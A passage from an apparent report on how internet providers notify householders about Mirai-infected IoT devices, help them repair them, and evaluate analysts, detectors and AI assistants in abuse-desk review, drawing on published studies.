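Other operators on the mailing list disagreed about how far to go. Benjamin Hatton, who works for a small provider, described customers who refused to unplug infected streaming boxes because they had bought them from well-known shops and got free television. Ramasubramanian (2026) asked what had happened to the walled gardens that Comcast and others had been working on, and urged providers to cut infected customers off. When another member objected that small providers can't classify attack traffic themselves, Ramasubramanian suggested feeds such as Shadowserver. Such feeds are useful for identifying devices that scan honeypots, but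 much less useful for boxes that only relay proxy traffic.

These are individual engineers' views, not a survey of what providers do. For customers who repeatedly refuse to act, Livingood allows increasingly strong measures, up to closing the account. But a customer who can't find the infected device may look just like one who refuses, so a person should examine the case before the provider closes the account.

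Some evidence suggests that providers' efforts reduce infections on a large scale. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) compared 342 providers in 83 countries using more than four years of darknet data. The quarter of providers that had done most to reduce other IoT malware had 48% lower Mirai infection rates than the quarter that had done least. Closing the network ports that Mirai commonly uses had no significant effect. The comparison can't separate the effects of providers' work from those of their customers' work, and well-run providers may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that a provider may gain more from a good general system for handling infected customers than from blocking a few ports.

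## Helping householders identify and repair the device

After the provider sends a notice, a repair can still fail because the householder misses the message, takes it for a scam, suspects the wrong device, doesn't know what to do, can't carry out the steps or never learns whether they worked.

The evidence on these failures comes from home customers, mostly in the Netherlands and Japan. Little of it applies to a company with a SOC, where a technician usually does the repair, though employees may also distrust an unexpected security message.

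### What 177 customers did about a Mirai infection

In *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (2021), Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues randomly assigned 177 infected customers of a Dutch provider and its subsidiary brand to three groups. One group went into quarantine with a notice, one got the notice only by email, and one got no notice for two weeks. A mail-server fault stopped 43 of the emails, so the researchers moved those customers to the group without a notice. This left 59 customers in quarantine, 16 with an email and 102 with no notice. The email group is therefore too small for a reliable comparison.

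The notice asked customers to take five steps. Two weeks later a researcher phoned everyone. Of the 95 people who described what they had done, 50 had received a notice.

| Step in the notice | Notified customers who said they did it |
|---|---|
| Identify the smart devices on the network | 46 of 50 |
| Change the device's password | 24 of 50 |
| Restart the device | 26 of 50 |
| Reset the router to its factory settings | 26 of 50 |
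| Change the router's password | 22 of 50 |
| All five steps | 12 of 50 |

Ten people identified a device and took none of the other steps. Some may still have solved the problem, because 17 of the 50 disconnected the device or stopped using it, which the notice had not suggested.

After two weeks, 43 of the 50 notified customers (86%) were clean, compared with 23 of the 45 interviewed customers (51%) who had received no notice. At least 11 of those 23 had taken none of the five steps, which means that many infections again ended without a deliberate repair.

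Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that following all the instructions raised the probability of cleanup by 32% in relative terms, so a 60% chance would become about 79%. This estimate is weak evidence, since it was significant only at the 10% level in the final model. It also can't separate the effect of following the steps from the effect of receiving the notice, because the calculation includes people who received no notice but has no variable for who received one. Those people took almost no steps and recovered less often. The experiment is therefore good evidence that notices lead people to do something useful, but not that these five steps are the right ones.

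The researchers also found that competing malware in the home reduced the probability of cleanup by 54%. This is partly a result of their definitions, because they treated scanning without Mirai's fingerprint as the sign of competing malware and counted any continued scanning as a failed cleanup.

The participants may have been more skilled than most customers. About a third blamed a Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists, because a new Mirai variant was exploiting a flaw in home-automation software that often runs on it. People who buy a cheap camera and never open its settings might do worse.

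### Noticing and believing the message

Quarantine makes a notice hard to miss. Of the customers interviewed, 37 of the 39 who were quarantined remembered reading their notice, as did 9 of the 11 who got only an email. In the earlier Mirai experiment, only 6 of 16 email recipients remembered reading theirs, so a provider can't count on email reaching people.

Customers who read a notice may take it for a scam. For *A Visit to the Crime Scene* (Bouwmeester, 2020), the Dutch provider KPN emailed customers with Mirai infections, and the researcher phoned them the next day. Three customers refused to take part because they didn't trust the call, and three of the 17 who agreed also had doubts. Five of the 17 said they would normally ignore a call from an anonymous number, which is how the researcher's call appeared.

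Even people who have asked for a security check can distrust the messages that follow. Sasaki and colleagues surveyed 4,103 users of "am I infected?", the Japanese service that checks home connections, and 325 complained that its emails seemed untrustworthy.

Such caution is sensible, because a scammer could send the same message. The safest way for a householder to check a notice is to ignore how it looks and contact the provider separately:

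- Don't use any link or phone number in the message.
- Type the provider's web address, open its app or call the number on a bill.
- Ask whether there is an open security case on the account, and compare the case number.
- Treat a request for a password, a payment or remote control of a computer as a scam.

This works only if the provider puts the notice in the customer's account and help-desk staff can see it. Customers in quarantine also need to be able to reach the account page.

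Other householders accept that the message is genuine but think it can't apply to them. Two of Bouwmeester's 17 participants believed that their antivirus software or virtual private network protected the whole home, but neither removes malware from a camera. Three gave the lack of symptoms as a reason not to act, although a device can attack strangers while working normally for its owner. The notice should correct both beliefs before giving any instructions.

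The notification should also explain how the customer would benefit from repairing the device. In the experiment with 177 people, only 11 of the 50 notified customers mentioned a concern for others, while most of those in quarantine wanted their internet connection back.

### Finding the device

*The Thing Doesn't Have a Name* (Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) analysed how the same 17 KPN customers tried to follow the notice while thinking aloud on the phone. Sixteen named a device they suspected, three of them the router. Most worked by elimination, ruling out the phones and computers first. Eight suspected a device that had been malfunctioning, which is a weak clue because cheap cameras often malfunction without any malware.

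No customer named more than one device as possibly infected. One customer with 22 connected devices suspected the doorbell, changed its password and restarted it. The infection disappeared and then came back, perhaps because the doorbell had never been infected or was not the only infected device.

The wording of the notice can also lead people to the wrong device. KPN's email gave video recorders, security cameras and printers as examples, and according to Bouwmeester, eight customers used this list to rule out all other devices. Mirai also infects routers, which were not on the list.

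It is unclear how often householders correctly identify the infected device. In the experiment with 177 customers, 87 of the 95 people interviewed named a device. Shodan, a search engine for devices that are reachable from the internet, listed a device at 36 of the 95 addresses, and 35 of those listings matched the customer's answer. That is encouraging, but a reachable device isn't necessarily infected. One person blamed a smart meter, a type of device with no known attacks. *Exploring the use of conversational agents to improve cyber situational awareness* (McDermott, 2020) found that users had difficulty identifying infected devices, though being able to question an assistant about their home network improved their awareness.

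A provider could do the Shodan search itself before sending the notice. If the same share of addresses had a listing, the provider could tell about 38% of customers which device to check first. It should still ask them to check their other devices.

### Carrying out the steps

Only 4 of the 17 customers completed every step that applied to them. Changing the device's password caused the most trouble. Of the 14 who hadn't blamed the router, three changed the password, four thought the device had none, and four didn't know how to change it. Two disconnected the device instead, and one didn't suspect any particular device. One camera had no brand name, and the friend who had installed it for the owner had died.

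Customers also had trouble resetting the router. The notice asked for a factory reset, which deletes the router's settings, but nine customers only switched it off and on again. KPN's help page explained both procedures and put the restart first. Some customers who understood the difference were reluctant to do a factory reset because they would have to set up remote access to their devices again.

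Fourteen of the 17 customers disappeared from the infection data for at least four days, but three reappeared within the next two weeks. The other 11 included all 4 who had completed the steps and 7 of the 13 who had not. These numbers are too small to show how much completing the steps helped. The researcher also helped customers with any steps they had failed at the end of the call, so the results reflect personal help as well as the notice.

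Householders often can't follow security advice because their device doesn't support it. *All Sorts of Other Reasons to Do It* (van Harten, Ganan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test of four standard pieces of government advice about passwords and updates on 40 consumer IoT devices. No device supported more than two, and only 13 supported two. An owner who can't find the password setting may have a device without one.

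### Why unusable advice persists

Van Harten and colleagues presented these results to people involved in a Dutch public awareness campaign, including officials, regulators, manufacturers and an internet provider. Fourteen people took part in interviews, a workshop or both. They all accepted that the advice didn't work for many devices but chose to continue the campaign, with minor changes at most. They expected new regulation of devices to solve the problem.

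The study attributes this to the participants' incentives. An organisation can get into serious trouble for giving no advice, but nobody penalises it for advice that householders can't follow. The study covers one campaign in one country, but a provider could easily have the same incentives. Sending a notice proves that the provider acted, even if the customer can't change the camera's password.

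An abuse desk has better information than a national campaign, because customers write back about steps that failed. If twenty owners of the same camera report that it has no password setting, staff should change the advice for that camera before sending it to more owners.

### Confirming the result

Removing malware from a camera usually produces no message confirming that it worked. In the experiment with 177 people, 37 quarantined customers remembered reading the notice, and 34 of them emailed the abuse desk. Twelve of those 34 hadn't understood the notice. The other 22 understood it and typically listed what they had done and asked whether it was enough.

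The "am I infected?" service lets people check for infections themselves. A visitor enters an email address and gets a result within minutes. The service looks for malicious traffic from the previous 24 hours, so anyone who repairs a device has to wait a day before checking again. Over 27 months, 114,747 people used it.

| | Malware infection | Vulnerable device |
|---|---|---|
| Users notified | 171 | 417 |
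| Returned for a usable second check | 67 | 151 |
| Showed improvement | 59 | 75 |
| Improved, as a share of those who returned | 88% | 50% |
| Improved, as a share of everyone notified | 35% | 18% |

The 88% success rate for infections covers only the people who checked again after at least 24 hours. The other 104, including 41 who checked again sooner, may have repaired their devices, given up or forgotten about the problem. The true rate could be anywhere from 35%, if none of them succeeded, to 95%, if all of them did. The service also had no comparison group, so some of the 59 who succeeded might have done so without its advice.

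A provider can avoid most of this uncertainty by doing the second check itself and sending the customer the result. In that message, as in its own records, it should write "not seen again" and not promise that the home is safe. Eight users of the Japanese service misunderstood what a clean result covered. One felt reassured about credit card fraud, which the service doesn't check for.

Users can also draw the wrong lesson from a successful cleanup. One user whose infection disappeared said that renaming the Wi-Fi network had fixed it. The researchers suspect that the change restarted the router, which removed the malware but left the original weakness in place.

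Sasaki and colleagues also asked users whose repair the service had not confirmed what had stopped them. Of the 62 who replied, 27 had not tried to fix the device. They could give more than one reason:

| Reason for not trying | People |
|---|---|
| Did not know how | 8 |
| Too difficult technically | 7 |
| A replacement would cost too much | 7 |
| The repair would affect how they used the device | 4 |
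| Did not own the device | 4 |
| Thought the warning was a false alarm | 2 |
| Forgot | 1 |
| Saw no need | 1 |

Only one person saw no need to act, so this small sample suggests that more alarming warnings would not help much. Clearer instructions, practical help or money for a new device would address far more of the reasons people gave.

### Warnings written by AI

A language model can turn a technical alert into instructions for a householder. In *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes*, Jüttner, Löffler and Buchmann (2025) tested which style people prefer. They had GPT-4o write 60 notices about imaginary incidents, using real detection rules and real product names. Short notices had two steps and about 100 words, while long ones had four steps and about 160 words.

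The notices also came in three levels of complexity. Beginner notices listed simple actions to take, such as switching a device off or getting help. Intermediate notices listed updates, resets and password changes, and expert notices used specialist terms. Each of 130 people rated 30 notices on how likable and understandable they were and how much they motivated the reader to act.

Readers of all technical skill levels rated the intermediate notices best. Beginner notices did better when they were long, and expert notices did slightly better when they were short. A provider could reasonably start with plain instructions for updating a device and changing its password.

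The study measured opinions of the notices without having anyone repair a device, so participants might have rated a notice highly and still failed to find the password setting. Only 11% described their technical skill as low or somewhat low, and none as very low, so the results are weak evidence about the customers who need the most help. Every notice also named the affected device, which a provider usually can't do.

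A popular notice can contain poor advice too. One example told the owner of a smart speaker to change the home's Wi-Fi password. That would disconnect every Wi-Fi device in the house without fixing a flaw in the speaker that attackers could reach over the internet. Before a provider sends AI-written instructions, someone should try them on the product or check them against its manual.

### A sample notice

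The following notice is for a customer whose address appeared in a reliable report of Mirai scanning. The provider would fill in the details.

An internet provider could send a householder this notice: "On Monday 4 May at 21:10, a device on your internet connection tried to break into devices elsewhere. It probably has a virus called Mirai. We can't see which device it is, and more than one may have the virus. Infected devices may seem to work normally, and antivirus software on your computer won't clean them. **If you have a medical or safety alarm, call us before you unplug or change anything it uses.** First, list your smart devices, such as cameras, video recorders, routers and storage drives. Include old ones and ones you rarely use, but leave out computers, phones and tablets. Next, change each device's password in its app or settings, and install any updates. If you can't find a password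 setting, unplug the device and call us. Then restart each device by unplugging it for ten seconds and plugging it in again. Finally, change your router's administrator password, which is usually different from the Wi-Fi password. Don't press the reset button unless we ask you to. We will watch for new attacks and message you on 18 May, or sooner if we see one. To check that this message is real, type our web address yourself or call the number on your bill, and give case number 4821. Don't trust a link or phone number just because it appears here. We will never ask for your password, a payment or control of your computer."

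The password change comes before the restart so that Mirai can't immediately reinfect the device. Unlike the Dutch notices, this one leaves out the factory reset, which many customers confused with a restart. Without a reset, the router may keep settings that expose a device to the internet, so staff should suggest one if the infection returns. No study has tested this wording, so a provider should watch a few customers try to follow it before sending it to thousands.

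### A script for support staff

A support call should add information that the notice couldn't contain. Staff can begin by giving the case number and inviting the customer to call back on the published number. They can then work through these points:

| Ask the customer | Use the answer to |
|---|---|
| Does anyone rely on the connection for an alarm, medical device or phone? | Protect that service before changing anything |
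| Which devices do you have, and which did you add recently? | List several suspects instead of settling on one |
| What maker and model does the label give? | Find out whether the device has a password setting and still gets updates |
| What exactly did you press, and what happened? | Tell a restart from a factory reset |
| Can you open the device's app or settings page? | Check whether the quarantine is blocking the repair |
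| Which devices are still unplugged? | Avoid mistaking a switched-off device for a repaired one |

The question about the app matters because many cameras can be managed only through the maker's cloud service. If the quarantine blocks that service, the customer can't change the password until staff allow access to the service.

If the provider can see the attack traffic as it happens, staff can also ask the customer to unplug the suspected devices one at a time until the traffic stops. If scanning stops when the customer unplugs the video recorder, for example, the recorder is probably the source. The customer should leave it unplugged until staff have explained how to secure it.

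A person should take over from the written instructions when:

- the customer doesn't understand the notice or can't name a suspect
- the device has no password setting, or the customer doesn't own it
- the infection comes back after an attempted repair
- the customer thinks someone they know may be controlling a camera
- the malware survives a restart.

Persistent malware can require a much longer repair. Bouwmeester and colleagues note that manufacturers' instructions for removing it can run to 20 steps or more, citing malware on QNAP storage drives as an example. Few people should have to attempt that alone. Householders who suspect that someone they know is controlling a camera need a different kind of help, because a message to the account could warn that person, and removing the camera could destroy evidence.

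The number of staff needed to help householders depends on how the provider contacts them. The Japanese service received only eight requests for direct help among 585 users with security problems, but it didn't add a support button until after 14 months. At the Dutch provider, nearly every quarantined customer who read the notice wrote in. A provider that uses quarantine should plan its staffing for a similar response rate.

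Bouwmeester and colleagues suggest that providers could sell assisted repair, but warn that customers may then see the notice as a sales trick. They propose offering the paid service only to customers who ask for help. Keeping basic help free would be safer still, since customers would also expect a scammer to demand payment.

### When the only remedy is a new device

Some devices can't be made safe because the maker has stopped issuing updates, the password is fixed or the malware came with the product. The Japanese service found unsupported devices in the homes of 86 users. The models had gone on sale between 2007 and 2016, and many probably still worked. In the service's survey, six owners of vulnerable devices gave cost as an obstacle, and five of them had unsupported devices.

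Staff should say plainly that another restart won't solve the problem. The householder should disconnect the device from the internet at once, even if a replacement has to wait. Some devices remain useful offline. A printer may work over a cable, for example, and a camera may record to a memory card. If the provider manages the router, it may be able to block the device's internet access while leaving the device on the home network, though it could still attack other devices in the home.

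The householder shouldn't sell the old device or give it away, because the next owner would have the same problem. Before taking it to a recycling centre, they should remove any memory card, erase their data and delete the device from its online account.

A householder may not have to pay for the replacement. In the European Union, sellers must make sure connected products get security updates for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect, so the owner of a fairly new device should ask the shop for a repair or replacement. Tenants should contact the landlord if the device belongs to the building. Anyone buying a new device should check how long the maker promises updates and whether the owner can change the password, because without these the new device may soon appear in the same abuse feed.

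## Learning from analysts' verdicts and testing whether review helps

An analyst's verdict can affect households long after the case closes. Engineers may use it as a training label to teach a detector what an infection looks like. They may use several months of verdicts to choose the score at which software quarantines a customer. If analysts repeatedly find that one kind of alert is false, engineers may write a suppression rule to hide it. These uses save work, but they can also cause software to repeat one analyst's mistake in thousands of homes.

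### How mistakes become permanent

Suppose analysts judge 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are real infections, with the 85% sensitivity and 10% false-positive rate from the earlier cost example. They label 250 alerts as infections, but 80 of those are harmless. The 750 alerts they dismiss include 30 real infections.

An engineer who treats these labels as the truth will misjudge new detectors. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 200 real infections, but it would appear to have a sensitivity of 68% (170 of 250) and a precision of 85% (170 of 200) when measured against the analysts' labels. A detector that copied all the analysts' labels, including the mistakes, would score 100% on both.

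Later evidence could correct analysts' labels, but often there is none. After an analyst dismisses a case, nobody has a reason to look at the device again unless it appears in another report, and a quiet infection may never lead to one.

Analysts also see an unrepresentative selection of cases. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) note in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that analysts in online fraud detection review only a small share of purchases, mostly those for which the software's prediction is uncertain. Software trained on their verdicts may do badly on the purchases nobody reviewed.

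Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was correct. A shop can find out that a purchase was fraudulent only if it accepts the payment. Similarly, a quarantined camera can't reach the honeypots that would confirm an infection. If the camera never reappears in the feed, the record doesn't show whether the quarantine led to a repair or the household was never infected. A provider that counts every such case as a success will include wrongful quarantines in the total.

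AI advice adds another source of error. Suppose an assistant is right about 80% of alerts and an analyst working alone is right about 85%, with independent errors. They would agree on 71% of alerts. If the analyst copies the assistant's verdict on 60% of alerts, agreement rises to about 88%. An engineer who treated the analyst's verdicts as correct would conclude that the assistant was about 88% accurate, and retraining the assistant on them would reinforce its mistakes. The operator should therefore record whether the analyst saw the advice before deciding, and measure the assistant only against verdicts where the analyst had not.

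### Exclusions that nobody removes

The best evidence on suppression concerns rules for company computers. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, such as "ignore this if the backup program did it".

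Across 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 86% ended up narrower than they began. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added.

The researchers used a program to find these changes. One researcher checked a sample by hand and confirmed 48 of the 58 detected exclusions that could be judged either way, so the true number is probably closer to 1,360 than 1,642. The program also misses some kinds of narrowing, but these errors are too small to explain the imbalance.

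Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest a plausible reason. Analysts usually reconsider a rule because it has fired, and an exclusion stops it from firing in the situation that might need another look. The timing fits, since about three-quarters of the removals came within a year. Exclusions also lasted about as long on rules that alone covered an attack technique as on rules with alternatives. However, the rules without alternatives had only 71 exclusions, too few to rule out a modest difference.

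One rule flags programs that load a Windows component used for backups, which ransomware also loads before encrypting files. In October 2022 its maintainers excluded everything in the "Program Files" folders and left a comment telling users to exclude only the specific programs they run. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

Of the exclusions based on a file's name or location, 64% would cover a malicious program that used the right filename, even if the attacker had no special access to the machine. The researchers recommend starting a review with the 12% that are both this easy to satisfy and broad. They can't say which exclusions are wrong, because that depends on what each organisation runs.

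A provider's rules for home devices could have the same weakness. If a rule ignores any device with a printer's name, malware only has to rename the device to avoid raising alerts. A rule that ignores a camera's contact with its maker's update server is harder to exploit, because an attacker would usually need control of that server. Every exclusion should have an owner and an expiry date, after which the alerts come back unless someone renews it. The provider can also have an analyst check a random sample of the suppressed alerts, which restores some of the evidence that the exclusion removed.

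### Choosing which traffic to label

Detectors also become outdated because devices change. For *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from 21 types of consumer IoT device in a laboratory for more than two years. They trained software to recognise each type from its traffic, and the software became less accurate as updates changed how the devices behaved. Retraining it every week on fully labelled traffic almost eliminated the decline, but required about 33,000 new labels a week.

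Looking for a method that took less work, the researchers built a drift detector, which flags traffic that doesn't fit what the software has learned about a device. Using the detector to set how much traffic to label each week, and then choosing that amount at random, worked better than labelling the flagged traffic. The second approach did poorly because the detector kept choosing similar examples and missed other new behaviour.

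| Labelling method | Share of traffic labelled | Mean F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident cases | 0.1% | 0.885 |
| Random, fixed amount | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| Random, amount varies at random | 0.050% | 0.880 |
| Random, amount set by drift | 0.083% | 0.893 |

Setting the amount of labelling according to drift cut it from 0.1% to 0.083% of traffic. The F1 score fell by only 0.004, less than it typically varies between repeated runs. But the reduction was small, from about 33 labels a week to 27. It is also uncertain whether this method is better than varying the amount at random, because the random method used far fewer labels.

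The most useful result for an abuse desk is that labeling randomly selected cases worked better than labeling the same number of cases the software was least confident about. Low-confidence cases are worth reviewing, but they don't show the errors the software makes with high confidence.

The method doesn't directly apply to detecting infections. The researchers knew which device had produced each piece of traffic, whereas finding out whether a home camera is infected takes an investigation. If 0.15% of homes are infected, a random sample of 33 homes will also usually contain no infections. A provider could use random samples to keep its device profiles current, but it needs honeypot reports or planted attacks to get enough examples of infections.

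### Audits and blind second verdicts

A random audit of dismissed alerts can estimate how many infections analysts miss. Suppose analysts confirmed 400 infections last year and dismissed 10,000 alerts. An auditor investigates a random sample of 300 dismissed alerts and finds 3 infections. That 1% rate suggests analysts missed about 100 infections. If all the confirmed infections were real, analysts caught 400 of about 500, a sensitivity of about 80%.

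The estimate is rough because it depends on three cases. The 95% confidence interval for the missed share runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the analysts could have missed between about 20 and 290 infections, and their sensitivity could be between 58% and 95%. This range is still useful to a manager who previously had no figure.

The auditor needs better evidence than the first analyst had, because an auditor who only rereads the same notes will often repeat the same mistake. For a home device, the auditor could wait two weeks to see whether any abuse feed lists the address, check a darknet, or ask the householder.

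Software should choose cases for a second review after the analysts have decided, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be selected. The operator can sample risky groups more heavily, such as alerts that an AI agent closed, if it corrects for this when calculating the total. An audit of dismissed alerts can't find infections that raised no alert. To find those, the provider has to compare its records with an independent source.

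A blind second verdict comes from another analyst who judges the same evidence without seeing the first verdict or any AI advice. It is cheaper than an audit and can expose unclear cases or inconsistent standards. If two analysts are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree on 82% of cases, and a senior colleague can examine the other 18%.

Agreement between two analysts doesn't show that they are right, since both may be unaware that the owner was watching the camera. Agreement can also be high by chance when infections are rare. Two analysts who each called a random 5% of alerts infected would agree on about 90% of all alerts. Their agreement on the alerts that at least one of them called infected is more informative.

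Reviewers also need to be able to answer "can't tell", because forcing them to choose would record a definite label for cases they were unsure about. When Dhananjeyan and Kumaran checked their program by hand, the reviewer couldn't decide 27 of the 120 cases from the evidence provided.

### Comparing the detector, the analyst and the two together

Audits can find mistakes, but to establish whether human review is worth having, the operator has to compare the detector alone, the analyst alone and the two together on the same cases. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI agents before companies use them, similarly treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption.

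The test cases need known answers and must include infections that the detector misses. Analysts working alone should see traffic summaries but no alert or score. No analyst should judge the same case twice, so one group can judge half the cases alone and the other half with the detector, while a second group does the reverse.

Suppose the test has 100 infected devices and 900 harmless ones. The next table uses invented results and the earlier costs of 80 for a missed compromise, 20 for a wrongful quarantine and 2 for a review. The last row adds 10 for each infected device that keeps attacking while awaiting review.

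| | Detector alone | Analyst alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed compromises | 10 | 25 | 19 |
| Wrongful quarantines | 90 | 45 | 9 |
| Cases a person reviews | 0 | 1,000 | 180 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 93% | 97% |
| Cost without delay | 2,600 | 4,900 | 2,060 |
| Cost with delay | 2,600 | 5,900 | 2,960 |

The combination makes the most correct decisions, but it misses nearly twice as many compromises as the detector alone. As in the model by Aljumaily and colleagues, false alarms fall while misses rise. Review is the best choice if waiting does no harm, but worse than automatic action if it does. A test that reported only accuracy would not show the additional misses or the effect of waiting.

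The operator should recalculate the costs for its own base rate, because far fewer than 10% of real homes are infected. Even then, the results will somewhat overstate how well the analysts perform, since people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

If the operator uses an AI assistant, it should also test the assistant without an analyst. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* gave language models two small sets of alerts to sort, and GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alerts and caught most of the real ones. One set had 50 real alerts and 50 false ones, and the other had only 5 real ones, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform on a home network. But newer models are stronger, and an analyst who improves on an old detector may add nothing to a current AI model.

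### When a combination beats its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test the common assumption that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations; 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

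On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments in the analysis, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. With photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

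These results are mainly of historical interest, because the experiments predate the AI agents that SOCs use today. The average loss may also have been shrinking across the studies analysed, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this kind of review automatically as new studies appear, and its latest run covers 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI still did better than people alone (g = 0.53). An operator deciding whether to keep its analysts needs to know how the combinations compare with the AI alone.

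People and a model working together can do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order with a language model's help scored about 10% higher than the better of people alone and the model alone. Ordering stock is very different from judging alerts, so the size of that gain is a poor guide to what an abuse desk could expect.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives conditions for a person and an AI together to outperform either one alone, assuming that the person's first verdict becomes final when it matches the AI's. The combination beats the AI alone only if the person rejects wrong advice more often than they stick to their own mistakes. It beats the person alone only if following the AI corrects more mistakes than it causes.

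In the earlier example of 100 alerts, the analyst correctly rejected the software's advice 4 times and wrongly rejected it 6 times, so the analyst and software together were right 78% of the time, compared with 80% for the software alone.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies, five of which used a simulated AI. The doctors gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

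| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Right advice rejected after a wrong first answer | Wrong advice accepted after a right first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
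| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |

Doctors and AI together did better than either alone in the last three studies, where the doctors were slightly better than the AI, but in none of the four where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern.

The researchers blame the four failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it, but their own counts don't support this well. Doctors in those studies seldom gave up a right first answer for wrong advice, and much more often kept a wrong answer after the AI had given them the right one.

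Before choosing a remedy, an abuse desk should therefore find out whether its staff more often accept bad AI advice or reject good advice. If they mostly reject good advice, warning them not to trust the AI will make things worse.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) conclude from a theoretical analysis that combining a person's and an AI's verdicts according to confidence can't improve on the more accurate of the two if they make too many of the same mistakes. An analyst who sees only the detector's evidence is likely to share its mistakes, while one who also has the customer's history or can phone the household is more likely to correct them.

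People may also need time to learn when the AI is wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the discouraging average result in the 2024 analysis reflects too little attention to such learning. Audits and planted attacks can give abuse-desk staff the feedback they usually lack.

### Planting attacks in a working SOC

Real attacks make poor test cases because nobody knows how many there were. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by adding known attacks. The tool keeps a library of recorded traffic from separate stages of an attack, such as scanning for targets or contacting a control server. It joins several recordings into a complete attack, changes the internet addresses to match the monitored network and replays the result to the SOC's sensors. The analysts investigate as usual, and the tool compares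 their reports with the attack it replayed.

The tool can do this in a live SOC or in a separate copy. The researchers made two isolated copies of a university department's SOC and fed them recorded background traffic. One copy used the detection software's default rules. In the other, the researchers switched off 2,753 rules (14% of those active) that reported things the university allowed, such as chat programs. The experiment tested whether the method could detect the effect of this small change.

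The analysts were 124 master's students, who worked mostly in pairs. After a short training session, they had 50 minutes to find two planted attacks. One imitated Mirai and set off several serious alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the Exim mail server and set off only one.

| | Default rules | Fewer irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 32 | 31 |
| Found the Mirai attack | 10 (31%) | 12 (39%) |
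| Found the Exim attack | 9 (28%) | 17 (55%) |
| Reports about anything else | 54 | 60 |

Removing irrelevant alerts nearly doubled the share of groups that found the Exim attack. The reported p-value of 0.03 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.04. With so few groups, the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 50 percentage points. The difference for Mirai was not significant.

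The experiment shows that planted attacks can reveal the effect of a change in a SOC. Its detection rates are weak evidence of how well professionals would do, since most of the students did not specialise in security. The students also knew there would be at least one attack and earned a bonus for finding an attacker, which probably explains some of their reports of things other than the attacks.

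An abuse desk can plant an invented entry, linked to a test account, in the abuse feed, but this tests only how staff handle the entry. To test detection as well, the provider can set up its own internet connection with a device that imitates Mirai's scanning towards a cooperating honeypot. If no alert reaches the analysts, the failure occurred before their review. The system must prevent either test from restricting a real customer's connection.

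### How many planted attacks a test needs

Small improvements are hard to detect. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a new procedure raises analysts' sensitivity from 85% to 90%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of planted attacks for each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)²

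Here a is 0.85, b is 0.90 and m is their average, 0.875. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The top of the fraction is about 1.714 and the bottom is 0.0025, so each group needs about 686 attacks, or 1,372 in total. Detecting a larger difference between a and b would take far fewer attacks.

| Sensitivities to tell apart | Planted attacks per group |
|---|---|
| 85% and 90% | 686 |
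| 80% and 90% | 199 |
| 70% and 90% | 62 |
| 50% and 90% | 20 |

Even 686 may be too few, because the formula assumes that all verdicts are independent. Verdicts from the same analyst are correlated, since a careless analyst will miss many attacks. If each analyst judges 35 attacks and the correlation between one analyst's verdicts is 0.05, the required number becomes 2.7 times as large, or about 1,850 per group.

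Testing both procedures on the same attacks can help, because only the attacks that one procedure catches and the other misses then affect the comparison. If the two disagree on 11% of attacks, about 343 attacks are enough, with different analysts judging the same attack under the two procedures.

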